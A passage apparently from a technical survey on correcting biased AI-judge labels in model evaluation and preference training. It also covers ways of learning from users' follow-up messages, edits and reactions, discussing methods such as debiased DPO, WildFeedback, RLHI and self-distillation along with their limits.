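A refined version gives the judge's figures only partial weight, depending on how closely they track the human ones. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 52.6% with a standard error of 2.0 points. Without a judge, it would take about 620 human labels to get the same precision.

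Without correction, the developer would report 62% with a standard error of 0.5 points, a precise figure that is wrong by about 9 points. In the simulations of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), confidence intervals based on uncorrected verdicts often missed the true value, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

Those simulations also included an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which estimates the judge's accuracy and uses it to infer the true rate from the judge's labels. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the correction reverses the formula for random flips, which means dividing by 1 − 2e. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, e is 0.4 and 1 − 2e is only 0.2, so the division makes sampling errors five times as large. The resulting intervals were about ten times as wide as those from newer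 methods.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. They considered yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a model's answer is right or whether it beats a rival's. The developer has true verdicts for a random sample and as many AI verdicts as they like. The AI verdicts can then multiply the value of the true ones by at most

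$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two. The limit applies to every method that is unbiased, meaning right on average.

Their main theorem shows that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels a developer needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

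Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and an older judge's verdicts are right 88% of the time. The judge misjudges 12% of the answers, but only 10% of them are incorrect, so the judge's errors outnumber the errors it is supposed to find. Developers face this problem whenever they evaluate a model that is better than any available judge.

The condition does not hold in the worked case above, where the judge agreed with people 80% of the time and model A won only about half its comparisons, but the saving was still less than a factor of two. When two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ equals 1 − 2e, where e is the judge's error rate. An error rate of 20% gives ρ² = 0.36 and a saving of a factor of about 1.6. The saving exceeds a factor of two only when the judge agrees with people on more than about 85% of pairs.

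In tests with real models, factors above two were rare. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons by experts, every factor stayed below two. On multiple-choice questions with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the savings slightly.

Dorner and colleagues note that a judge can save more human labels if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. More sophisticated sampling can help a little, though in their experiments it rarely raised the saving above a factor of two.

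The correction is needed even when a judge has high agreement with people. A judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, its uncorrected verdicts therefore rank two models reliably only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

### Correcting the training itself

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average. In the worked case, the developer learns that A wins about 53% of comparisons, but not which of the judge's 6,200 verdicts for A were wrong. Training uses the individual labels, so Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the error that training minimises.

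Their main method, debiased DPO, first computes the usual DPO error on the AI-labelled pairs. The AI judge then also labels the pairs that people have labelled. For each of these, the method takes the error under the judge's label minus the error under the human label, and subtracts the average difference:

$$L = \underset{\text{AI-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}} \; \ell(\text{AI label}) \; - \; \underset{\text{human-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}} \; w \left[ \ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label}) \right]$$

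Here ℓ is the DPO error for one pair. The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree, and otherwise the term pushes the policy towards the person's choice. If most disagreements involve long answers that only the judge chose, these terms offset the reward for length across the whole dataset.

The weight w corrects for differences between the human-labelled and AI-labelled answers. Human labels often come from an older dataset, with answers by other writers or models. If the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers is twice as likely as the old source to write each answer in a human-labelled pair, that pair gets a weight of four. Developers usually have to estimate these weights.

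The guarantee for this method rests on several assumptions. Both sets must have the same mix of prompts, and the human-labelled answers must cover the kinds of answer the current model writes. People must label pairs independently, and their choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a single reward. The last assumption is doubtful when groups of people want different things.

If these and some technical conditions hold, the trained policy's shortfall against the best possible one has three sources: the limited number of AI labels, the limited number of human labels, and errors in the weights. The part due to the limited number of human labels depends on the judge's disagreement rate divided by that number. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this part as much as doubling the number of human labels.

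A second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's answers to the old one's, then subtracts the judge's estimated error. It generates fresh answers at every step and does not need the Bradley-Terry formula. The proof that DIPO makes the best possible use of human labels covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy, not training.

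To test the methods, Xia and colleagues gave AI judges artificial biases until they agreed with the target labels only 63–67% of the time. The judge for movie reviews favoured the answer listed first, the one for summaries favoured length, and the one for dialogue favoured text that it was itself likely to write. By default, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained policy won:

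| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered 55% of the loss from biased labels for reviews, 29% for summaries and 35% for dialogue. The dialogue result is the least certain because its figures have the widest margins of error, at nearly two points. Each figure also comes from a single training run. For summaries, debiased DPO beat ordinary DPO by 69.5% to 67.1% even when only 5% of pairs had target labels.

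DIPO improved summaries from 65.6% to 69.8% according to Claude Haiku 5.5, which had supplied the target labels. According to a GPT model that had no part in training, it made them slightly worse, from 67.7% to 67.0%. A version with an added term for human labels did better with both judges. But that term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the gain may not come entirely from the labels.

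Models, not people, produced all the labels in these experiments. A sentiment model produced the target labels for reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 produced those for summaries and dialogue. The results show that the method can recover one model's preferences from another model's biased labels. People disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices, so their labels would probably give a less clear correction.

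### Human checks that depend on the judge

All these corrections assume that the human labels are an independent standard. They may not be, especially if annotators see the AI label before giving their own, as they do when asked to review AI labels.

In the worked case, people disagreed with the judge on 80 of 400 pairs. If reviewers saw the judge's verdicts and accepted a third of those they would otherwise have rejected, the measured error would fall from 9 points to 6, and the corrected figure would rise from 53% to 56%. The correction would be less accurate, but the judge would look better because measured agreement would rise from 80% to about 87%.

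*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied how people review AI suggestions. The researchers showed 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and asked whether the figure was correct. They wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied three conditions: whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate participants could earn a bonus.

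Participants who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The bonus and the quality of the first three suggestions had no clear effect.

Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics were more accurate overall. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Human review may therefore miss the errors that developers most need it to catch.

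The experiment does not show how much the suggestions changed people's answers, because no group worked without them. Participants may have missed the harder errors simply because the rules were difficult. The task also had right answers, unlike many preference comparisons. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewing automatic labels produced more systematic errors than labelling from scratch. They also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality if they all saw the same suggestions.

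Annotators can also share errors. *Rater State Bias* notes that people who work under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction. The standard error formula assumes independent labels, so it would understate the uncertainty in that case.

Existing human labels are not always a good standard either. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels in two public datasets wherever a model trained on them preferred the rejected answer. This changed 25% of one dataset and 20% of the other, and DPO then produced better policies than with the original labels. The paper's own method sends people the cases that AI finds hardest, which are hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones, so mistaken human labels are more likely to affect later rounds.

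Developers can keep the checks independent by having annotators label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. This takes longer than reviewing the verdicts, but only for the sample. It does not reveal errors that the annotators and the judge share, such as a preference for a confident tone, because the correction measures only the difference between their labels.

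## Learning from what users write next

Users may notice faults that annotators and AI judges both miss. The customer with the late parcel noticed one and replied, "But where is my parcel?" A user's next message after an answer, called a follow-up message, costs the developer almost nothing to collect, but it is not yet a preference label. Researchers have found several ways to train on follow-up messages, and these methods differ mainly in how much of the work a language model does.

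### Feedback in chat logs

Much of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. According to Shi and colleagues, its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in return for permission to keep their conversations. The creators used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, but published scrambled IP addresses, which can still suggest that several conversations came from one person. Most conversations end after one answer, so only 148,715 can contain a follow-up message.

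Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, studied another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which covers 25 models. One of them read the first 300 conversations with a follow-up and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback of five kinds:

| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
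| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

Developers can use a user's correction to produce a better answer, while a reply like "That's incorrect" shows only that the answer was bad. Users who rephrase a request often write as if the first exchange had not happened. If the second answer is better, the two can form a preference pair. A request for clarification is a milder criticism, since it suggests that the answer was on the right track but incomplete.

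People do not always agree on what counts as feedback. A second annotator reread 68 of the conversations, and agreement between the two annotators on whether a message was feedback had a kappa of 0.65. When both identified a message as feedback, they assigned it the same type 79% of the time. For example, "But where is my parcel?" could reasonably count as a rephrased request or a request for clarification.

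Users rarely praise a model, probably because correcting it helps them get what they want and thanking it does not. Training data from follow-up messages therefore over-represents dissatisfied users. Users may give more feedback than they once did. Earlier researchers found only 11 pieces of feedback in 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, although the chatbot made 48 errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more of better models and talk to them more naturally.

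To find feedback in the whole collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, the five definitions and asked it to copy out each passage of feedback. A script discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, Mixtral returned 134 passages. Of these, 58 were correct, and they made up slightly more than half of the real feedback in those conversations. Mixtral assigned the right kind of feedback in only 38 cases.

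Some of these errors are debatable. When one user asked a model how it worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?", Mixtral classified the second message as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question. But when the prompt left out the five definitions and asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, Mixtral returned 693, none of which matched the hand-labelled feedback. Some were the users' original requests, which came before there was any answer to judge.

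Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the method on 334,319 conversations and extracted 173,859 examples of feedback. They then trained three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. An annotator who compared the largest model's answers from before and after this training preferred the later ones 77% of the time.

Most of that improvement did not depend on the praise. The starting model had learned only to predict text, so any examples of chat answers would help it. A version trained on random answers from the same logs beat the starting model in 75% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 78% for the version trained on praised answers. The difference was four points according to one reward model and six according to another. Further training that included answers users had complained about added another one to four points.

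### WildFeedback

Shi and colleagues used each user's complaint to produce a better answer, which gave them the preference pairs that DPO needs. They did not train directly on the answers that users praised or criticised.

The procedure starts from a list of signs that a user is satisfied or dissatisfied. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin et al., 2024) introduced Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR), a method for writing such lists. SPUR repeatedly prompts GPT-4 with conversations rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down until it arrives at general criteria. A model can then use the criteria to score new conversations. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), for example, subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score for a result between −100 and 100. Researchers still use the approach for comparison,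 as in the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026).

Shi and colleagues adapted nine satisfaction criteria and nine dissatisfaction criteria from SPUR. Some are easy to recognise, such as thanking the model, pointing out a factual error or asking for a revision, but others require a guess about the user's state of mind. Sharing personal details or making a friendly joke can count as satisfaction. Expecting something the model cannot do counts as dissatisfaction, so the data can include unreasonable complaints.

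The next step was detection. GPT-4o read the 148,715 conversations and marked 8,186 messages as satisfied and 27,711 as dissatisfied. Four annotators labelled 50 conversations as a check:

| | Satisfaction | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between GPT-4o and people | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Kappa between people | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Share of GPT-4o's detections that were correct | 73.2% | 83.3% |
| Share of real cases that GPT-4o found | 73.6% | 48.4% |

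GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, but it missed about half of the dissatisfied messages, which are the ones used to make preference pairs. Missing them at random would do little harm, because the logs contain plenty of them. But if GPT-4o mostly missed polite or indirect complaints, the training data would mainly reflect users who complain bluntly.

GPT-4o then wrote full-sentence summaries of what each user wanted, such as that the user prefers concise and direct answers. In the main version of the dataset, the answer that drew the complaint became the rejected answer. GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer using the conversation up to that point, with its summary of the user's wishes as an extra instruction. Because some users want harmful content, the researchers also instructed it to keep the response safe. This produced 20,281 samples.

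No user saw the new answers. In the parcel example, GPT-4o might correctly write in its summary that the customer wants to know where the parcel is. It has no access to the shop's tracking system, so a good answer would ask for the order number. An answer with an invented location would fit the summary better, and if GPT-4o wrote one, training on the pair would teach the policy to make things up.

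In a second version, the policy wrote both answers itself, one with the summary and one without, so the user had seen neither. GPT-4o compared the two and kept the pair only if the answer written with the summary won, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs, depending on the policy. The main version had no such filter. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4o judged its new answer better than the original in just over 70% of cases, so the preferred answer may be no better in nearly 30% of the main version's pairs.

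These comparisons used what Shi and colleagues call checklist-guided evaluation, in which the judge receives the summary of the user's wishes as a checklist. Without the checklist, GPT-4o often chose the answer written without regard to those wishes, so a judge that sees only the conversation cannot reliably work out what a particular user wants. But the checklist also favours the new answers by design, because GPT-4o or the policy wrote them to satisfy the same summary. If the summary is wrong about what the user wanted, the checklist is too. Human annotators, who were not the users who had complained, also judged answers using the checklist. GPT-4o agreed with them 57% of the time, while they agreed with one another 63% of the time.

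### WildFeedback against UltraFeedback

Shi and colleagues trained three models on WildFeedback and, for comparison, on 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues built from GPT-4's labels. They replaced UltraFeedback's answers with new ones from GPT-4o or from the policy, and had GPT-4o choose the better answer. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each model won against a fixed rival, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. Arena-Hard contains 500 technical problems.

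| Policy and source of preferred answers | AlpacaEval: before | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback | Arena-Hard: before | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, GPT-4o | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Phi 3, itself | 24.3 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3, itself | 22.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
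| Qwen 2, GPT-4o | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 24.9 | 27.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 2, itself | 28.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 36.1 |

Shi and colleagues write that models trained on WildFeedback consistently did better, but there are exceptions. Qwen 2 trained on GPT-4o's answers scored lower than its UltraFeedback counterpart on AlpacaEval (39.4% against 40.6%) and MT-Bench (7.60 against 7.66 out of 10). Without the length correction, the UltraFeedback models also scored higher in three of the six AlpacaEval comparisons. Across all four measures, the WildFeedback models scored higher in 19 of 24 comparisons, often by a point or two.

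Even these wins do not show that the users' complaints improved the models. WildFeedback's prompts are real conversations averaging 929 tokens, while UltraFeedback's prompts average 159. Models trained on WildFeedback may have done better because its prompts are longer and more varied, regardless of the complaints. Separating the two effects requires training on the same conversations with the complaints removed.

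The researchers also tested the models on 540 new samples from WildFeedback. They grouped the users' requests and wishes into 70 clusters and took the most typical cases from each, so the test is weak evidence about people with unusual wishes. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback won 45.5% of comparisons with its UltraFeedback counterpart and lost 38.8%. With the checklist, it won 50.8%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and had also written the preferred answers for both models. Any preference leakage of the kind Li, Sun and colleagues measured should therefore affect both about equally, though it could exaggerate both models' improvement over the original Llama 3.

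From the criteria to the final test, language models do six jobs:

1. GPT-4 derives the criteria from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
2. GPT-4o decides which messages express dissatisfaction.
3. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted.
4. GPT-4o or the policy writes the preferred answer.
5. GPT-4o filters the pairs when the policy writes the answers.
6. GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo grades the trained model.

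Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's detection and its checklist-guided grading against annotators' judgments. They report no similar check of the summaries, although an error in a summary would affect the new answer, the filter and the grading.

### Rewrites for particular users

WildFeedback is designed to capture what most users want. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta paper by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes an approach called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which is designed to learn what each user wants as well.

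GPT-4o classified the user messages in WildChat's longer conversations. About 27% were opening requests, 40% new requests, 27% new attempts at the same task with some feedback, 5% repeats without feedback, and 1% praise. After the fifth exchange, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

GPT-4o made this classification from the user's first request and the later message, without seeing the answer in between. This makes it hard to tell a complaint from an ordinary next question. In one example, a user building a fictional world asked about the cultural meaning of wearing a hood, and then asked how different social classes saw it. Jin and colleagues count the second message as feedback because it shows which perspective the user valued, but the user may have been curious about something else.

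Estimates of how much feedback WildChat contains vary for the same reason. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method found feedback in 48.5% of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations. Shi and colleagues put the share at 12.8% of all multi-turn conversations, a figure that counts conversations with both praise and complaints twice.

In user-guided rewrites, the model revises its earlier answer in response to the user's follow-up message. The revised answer becomes the preferred response, and the earlier answer becomes the rejected one. A language model also reads the user's messages across many conversations and writes up to five points about how they like the model to respond, a summary that Jin and colleagues call a persona.

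They then train with a version of DPO that takes the persona into account. For a conversation x, a persona p, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the error to minimise is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(y^{+}) - r(y^{-})\big), \qquad r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, p)}$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is ordinary DPO except that every probability depends on the persona as well as the conversation. The policy can therefore learn to write short answers for one user and long answers for another. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split over length, if personas identified the right group for nine users in ten, a policy that followed them would satisfy 90% of users instead of at most 60%.

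To see how much users differ, the researchers summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users:

| | Preference | Share | Opposite preference | Share | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert-level | 59.8% | Suitable for beginners | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Detail | Expansive | 49.9% | Concise | 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Serious and formal | 84.5% | Casual and humorous | 4.9% | 10.6% |
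| Structure | Clearly structured | 77.1% | Free-form | 9.1% | 13.8% |

Users disagree most about how much detail they want, which fits the disagreements over length that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found among annotators. But these preferences are inferred from users' messages rather than from a survey, so someone who asks for help with business letters may seem to prefer a formal tone in everything. Jin and colleagues note that some users want different things in different subjects, such as step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick advice on daily life.

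Another weakness of the data is that the users' follow-up messages respond to ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers replaced with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. In one conversation, a user asked for an essay of 2,000 words and then objected, "i said 2000 + word". Llama's essay may have been long enough, in which case the objection would not apply to it.

### What the follow-up messages add

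Unlike Shi and colleagues, Jin and colleagues tested having the model write new answers to the same requests without seeing the follow-up message or its first attempt. They also tried a separate method that doesn't require a follow-up message, in which the model writes 64 answers to a request and a reward model picks the best and the worst, with or without the persona.

The table compares these methods on real conversations from 100 users and on AlpacaEval. For the real conversations, the trained models received a persona when answering, and OpenAI's o3 used the user's persona to judge whether that user would prefer the new model's answer or the original ChatGPT one. The figures are percentages of comparisons won.

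| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Real conversations | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up message | 47.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites with the follow-up message | 54.9 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without the persona | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| Reward model with the persona | 52.5 | 77.9 |

On real conversations, rewriting without the user's follow-up message accounted for 16.0 points of the improvement, and including the message added another 7.6. On AlpacaEval, including it added only half a point. The follow-up messages therefore helped mainly with what those users wanted, and much less with general requests. WildFeedback's advantage over UltraFeedback on AlpacaEval may likewise come more from its conversations than from the users' complaints.

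Ten people also compared answers in 50 exchanges each, and preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases. This supports the conclusion from o3's evaluation that training helped, but they were judging conversations that others had started.

The gains from training on the rewrites also depended heavily on filtering. The filter discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, as well as pairs with a short or very low-scoring rejected answer or a large gap between the two scores. Training improved results on real conversations by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues conclude that such data are noisy and need quality control. However, filtering also lets the reward model's scores override users' requests. If someone asks for a plainer answer and the reward model still scores the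 elaborate one higher, the filter discards the plainer rewrite and the policy isn't trained on that preference.

RLHI's results on reasoning come from a simulated user, because Jin and colleagues found no public collection of conversations in which people discuss hard problems with a model. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed out the first faulty step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but did not correct it. Training on the model's rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accuracy rose on all four, including two that cover science and general knowledge.

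The simulated users always knew where the first error was, because human experts had marked it. Many real users ask for a solution because they cannot find one themselves, so they may not be able to spot the error. The researchers also do not report a test in which the model rewrote its solutions without the comment, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the comment.

### Training without labels or new answers

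WildFeedback and user-guided rewrites both need a model to write a better answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) removes this step. A model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply, and the method relies on this ability.

The model first answers as usual. After the follow-up message arrives, the developer puts the same conversation back into the model with the message added to the prompt as a hint about what the user will say. The model does not write a new answer. It calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the old one. For the token yᵢ, the training signal is

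$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation before the answer, o is the follow-up message, and y with the subscript <i is the part of the answer before this token. The ratio compares the token's probability with and without the message. If the message makes the token less likely, the logarithm is negative and training makes the token less likely in future, even when no such message is in the prompt. If it makes the token more likely, training reinforces it. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model with the hint teaches the model without it.

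In one of their examples, a user tells the model to answer YES or NO to the question of whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

| Token | Probability before the objection | Probability after it | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
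| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

With these numbers, almost the whole penalty falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped. "YES" gets a slight boost. The later words get small penalties because once the sentence has begun, "is" is still the natural word after "water", whatever the user wanted. Making the comma less likely makes the alternatives more likely, including ending the answer there. A preference label would have shown only that the whole answer was worse than another one.

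The signal is weak when the user's next message is unrelated to the answer. When the model drafted an email and the user then asked for 27 times 4, the log-ratios were close to zero throughout. The researchers sometimes saw slightly positive values when the topic changed, as if moving on were a mild sign of approval. It may often be one, but some users change the subject because they have given up.

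Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that, under idealised assumptions, the average log-ratio for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the model follows Bayes' rule, so that reading the follow-up raises the probability of answers that would tend to provoke it. This assumption would give the wrong result for complaints. "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely after a long answer than after a one-word answer, so Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable and training would reinforce it. In practice, the model is prompted to use the message as guidance for its answer, not to guess which answer provoked it. The case for the method therefore rests on its experimental results.

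The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contained some 50,000 follow-up messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the models were rescoring other models' words. The table gives scores before and after training:

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard: mathematics and coding | ArenaHard: creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
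| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B's score on ArenaHard's mathematics and coding problems fell from 9.0 to 7.8, the only clear loss. The same model had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Most of the other changes were small, several under half a point. The gains on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, are useful evidence because a program rather than an AI judge checks the answers.

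Training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitating them does not explain the gains.

The training signal needs no labels, but these conversations came from WildFeedback, where GPT-4o had already selected them for signs of feedback. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B with conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the score for mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Self-distillation can still work without another model selecting the conversations, but it works less well.

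The method can also adapt a model to one person. A simulated user who wanted concise, casual and simple answers responded to Qwen3-4B's summaries of Reddit posts. A judge preferred the adapted model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 responses, and in over 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 responses, the model reversed its style too. One model played both the user and the judge, using the same description of the user's tastes, and the simulated user commented only on those tastes. Real users mix several concerns in a message and are rarely so consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that such quick adaptation could let users steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

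### Where model judgement enters

All three methods start from something a real user wrote, but they leave different decisions to language models:

| | WildFeedback | User-guided rewrites | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding feedback | GPT-4o, using 18 criteria | GPT-4o, from the user's messages alone | Not required, though the main tests used WildFeedback's selection |
| Interpreting it | GPT-4o writes a summary | The model reads the message while rewriting | The policy rescores the answer |
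| Writing a better answer | GPT-4o or the policy | Llama 3.1 8B | Not required |
| Filtering | GPT-4o, if the policy wrote the answers | A reward model | None |
| Grading the trained model | GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | o3, GPT-4 Turbo and ten people | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1, a program and an answer key |

In the main version of WildFeedback, GPT-4o wrote every preferred answer, while GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones. A policy trained on these pairs can learn to tell the answers apart by GPT-4o's phrasing and formatting, without learning anything about what users wanted. Having the policy write both answers avoids this problem but requires discarding about half of the pairs.

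With user-guided rewrites, both answers come from Llama, so style is less of a problem. The reward model is the greater risk, because its learned preferences determine which users' wishes pass the filter.

Self-distillation has no separate author or filter, so its training signal depends on how the policy interprets the follow-up message. If the policy misinterprets the message, it penalises the wrong words, and if it accepts a mistaken correction, it learns the mistake. Developers can read WildFeedback's summaries and correct bad ones, but self-distillation produces only a score for each token. These scores can show which words the policy is now less likely to use, but not how it interpreted the message.

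A change of mind can mislead any of these methods. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The first recipe met the request as written. Treating the second message as a complaint would teach the policy that people who ask for pasta want vegan pasta. The paper uses Gemini 3 Flash to keep only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. This filter adds another decision by a model and removes the personal preferences that RLHI is meant to learn.

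The form of the feedback also matters, especially for self-distillation. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on mathematics problems and varied the hint it received. When the hint was a complete correct solution, the log-ratios were negative across almost all of the model's own solution, even when that solution was right, because the two solutions differed in wording and notation. When the hint was a step-by-step critique that repeated the correct steps word for word and changed only the wrong ones, the penalty fell near the error. Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique and 30.6% with the complete solution, on a test of only 30 problems.

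Users rarely write such critiques. Someone who dislikes one sentence in a draft may paste in their own version of the whole paragraph. If self-distillation treats that paragraph the way Kara and Ersoy's model treated a complete solution, it will penalise the sentences the user was happy with as well as the one they disliked.

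## Learning from reactions, clicks and edits

Most users respond to an answer by tapping a heart, copying a paragraph, editing a sentence or ignoring a suggestion, rather than by writing down what they think of it. A developer can record these actions without a language model, but must still decide what each one means.

### What each signal costs the user

A signal that takes effort is usually rarer than a tap, but it tends to reveal more about the answer:

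| Signal | Cost to the user | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping an answer | Nothing | Very little, since satisfied users also move on |
| Thumbs or emoji | A tap | The answer pleased or annoyed the user enough to react |
| Accepting a suggestion | One key press | The suggestion looked right at first sight |
| Copying | A few seconds | The user has a use for the text |
| Editing | Seconds to minutes | What was wrong, and what the user wanted instead |
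| Leaving code in place | The risk that it fails later | The code was good enough to rely on |
| Returning the next week | Time | The user values the product as a whole |

A user's return is close to what a company ultimately wants, but it is hard to train on. Before coming back, the user may have read dozens of answers, and the record does not show which of them led to the return.

### Heart reactions at Meta

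In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot to get more heart reactions, using a method they call RLUF. Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a message and selecting the emoji, which they do for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

The researchers chose hearts after checking which signals predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who enjoy a chatbot probably both react more and return more, so these figures do not show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

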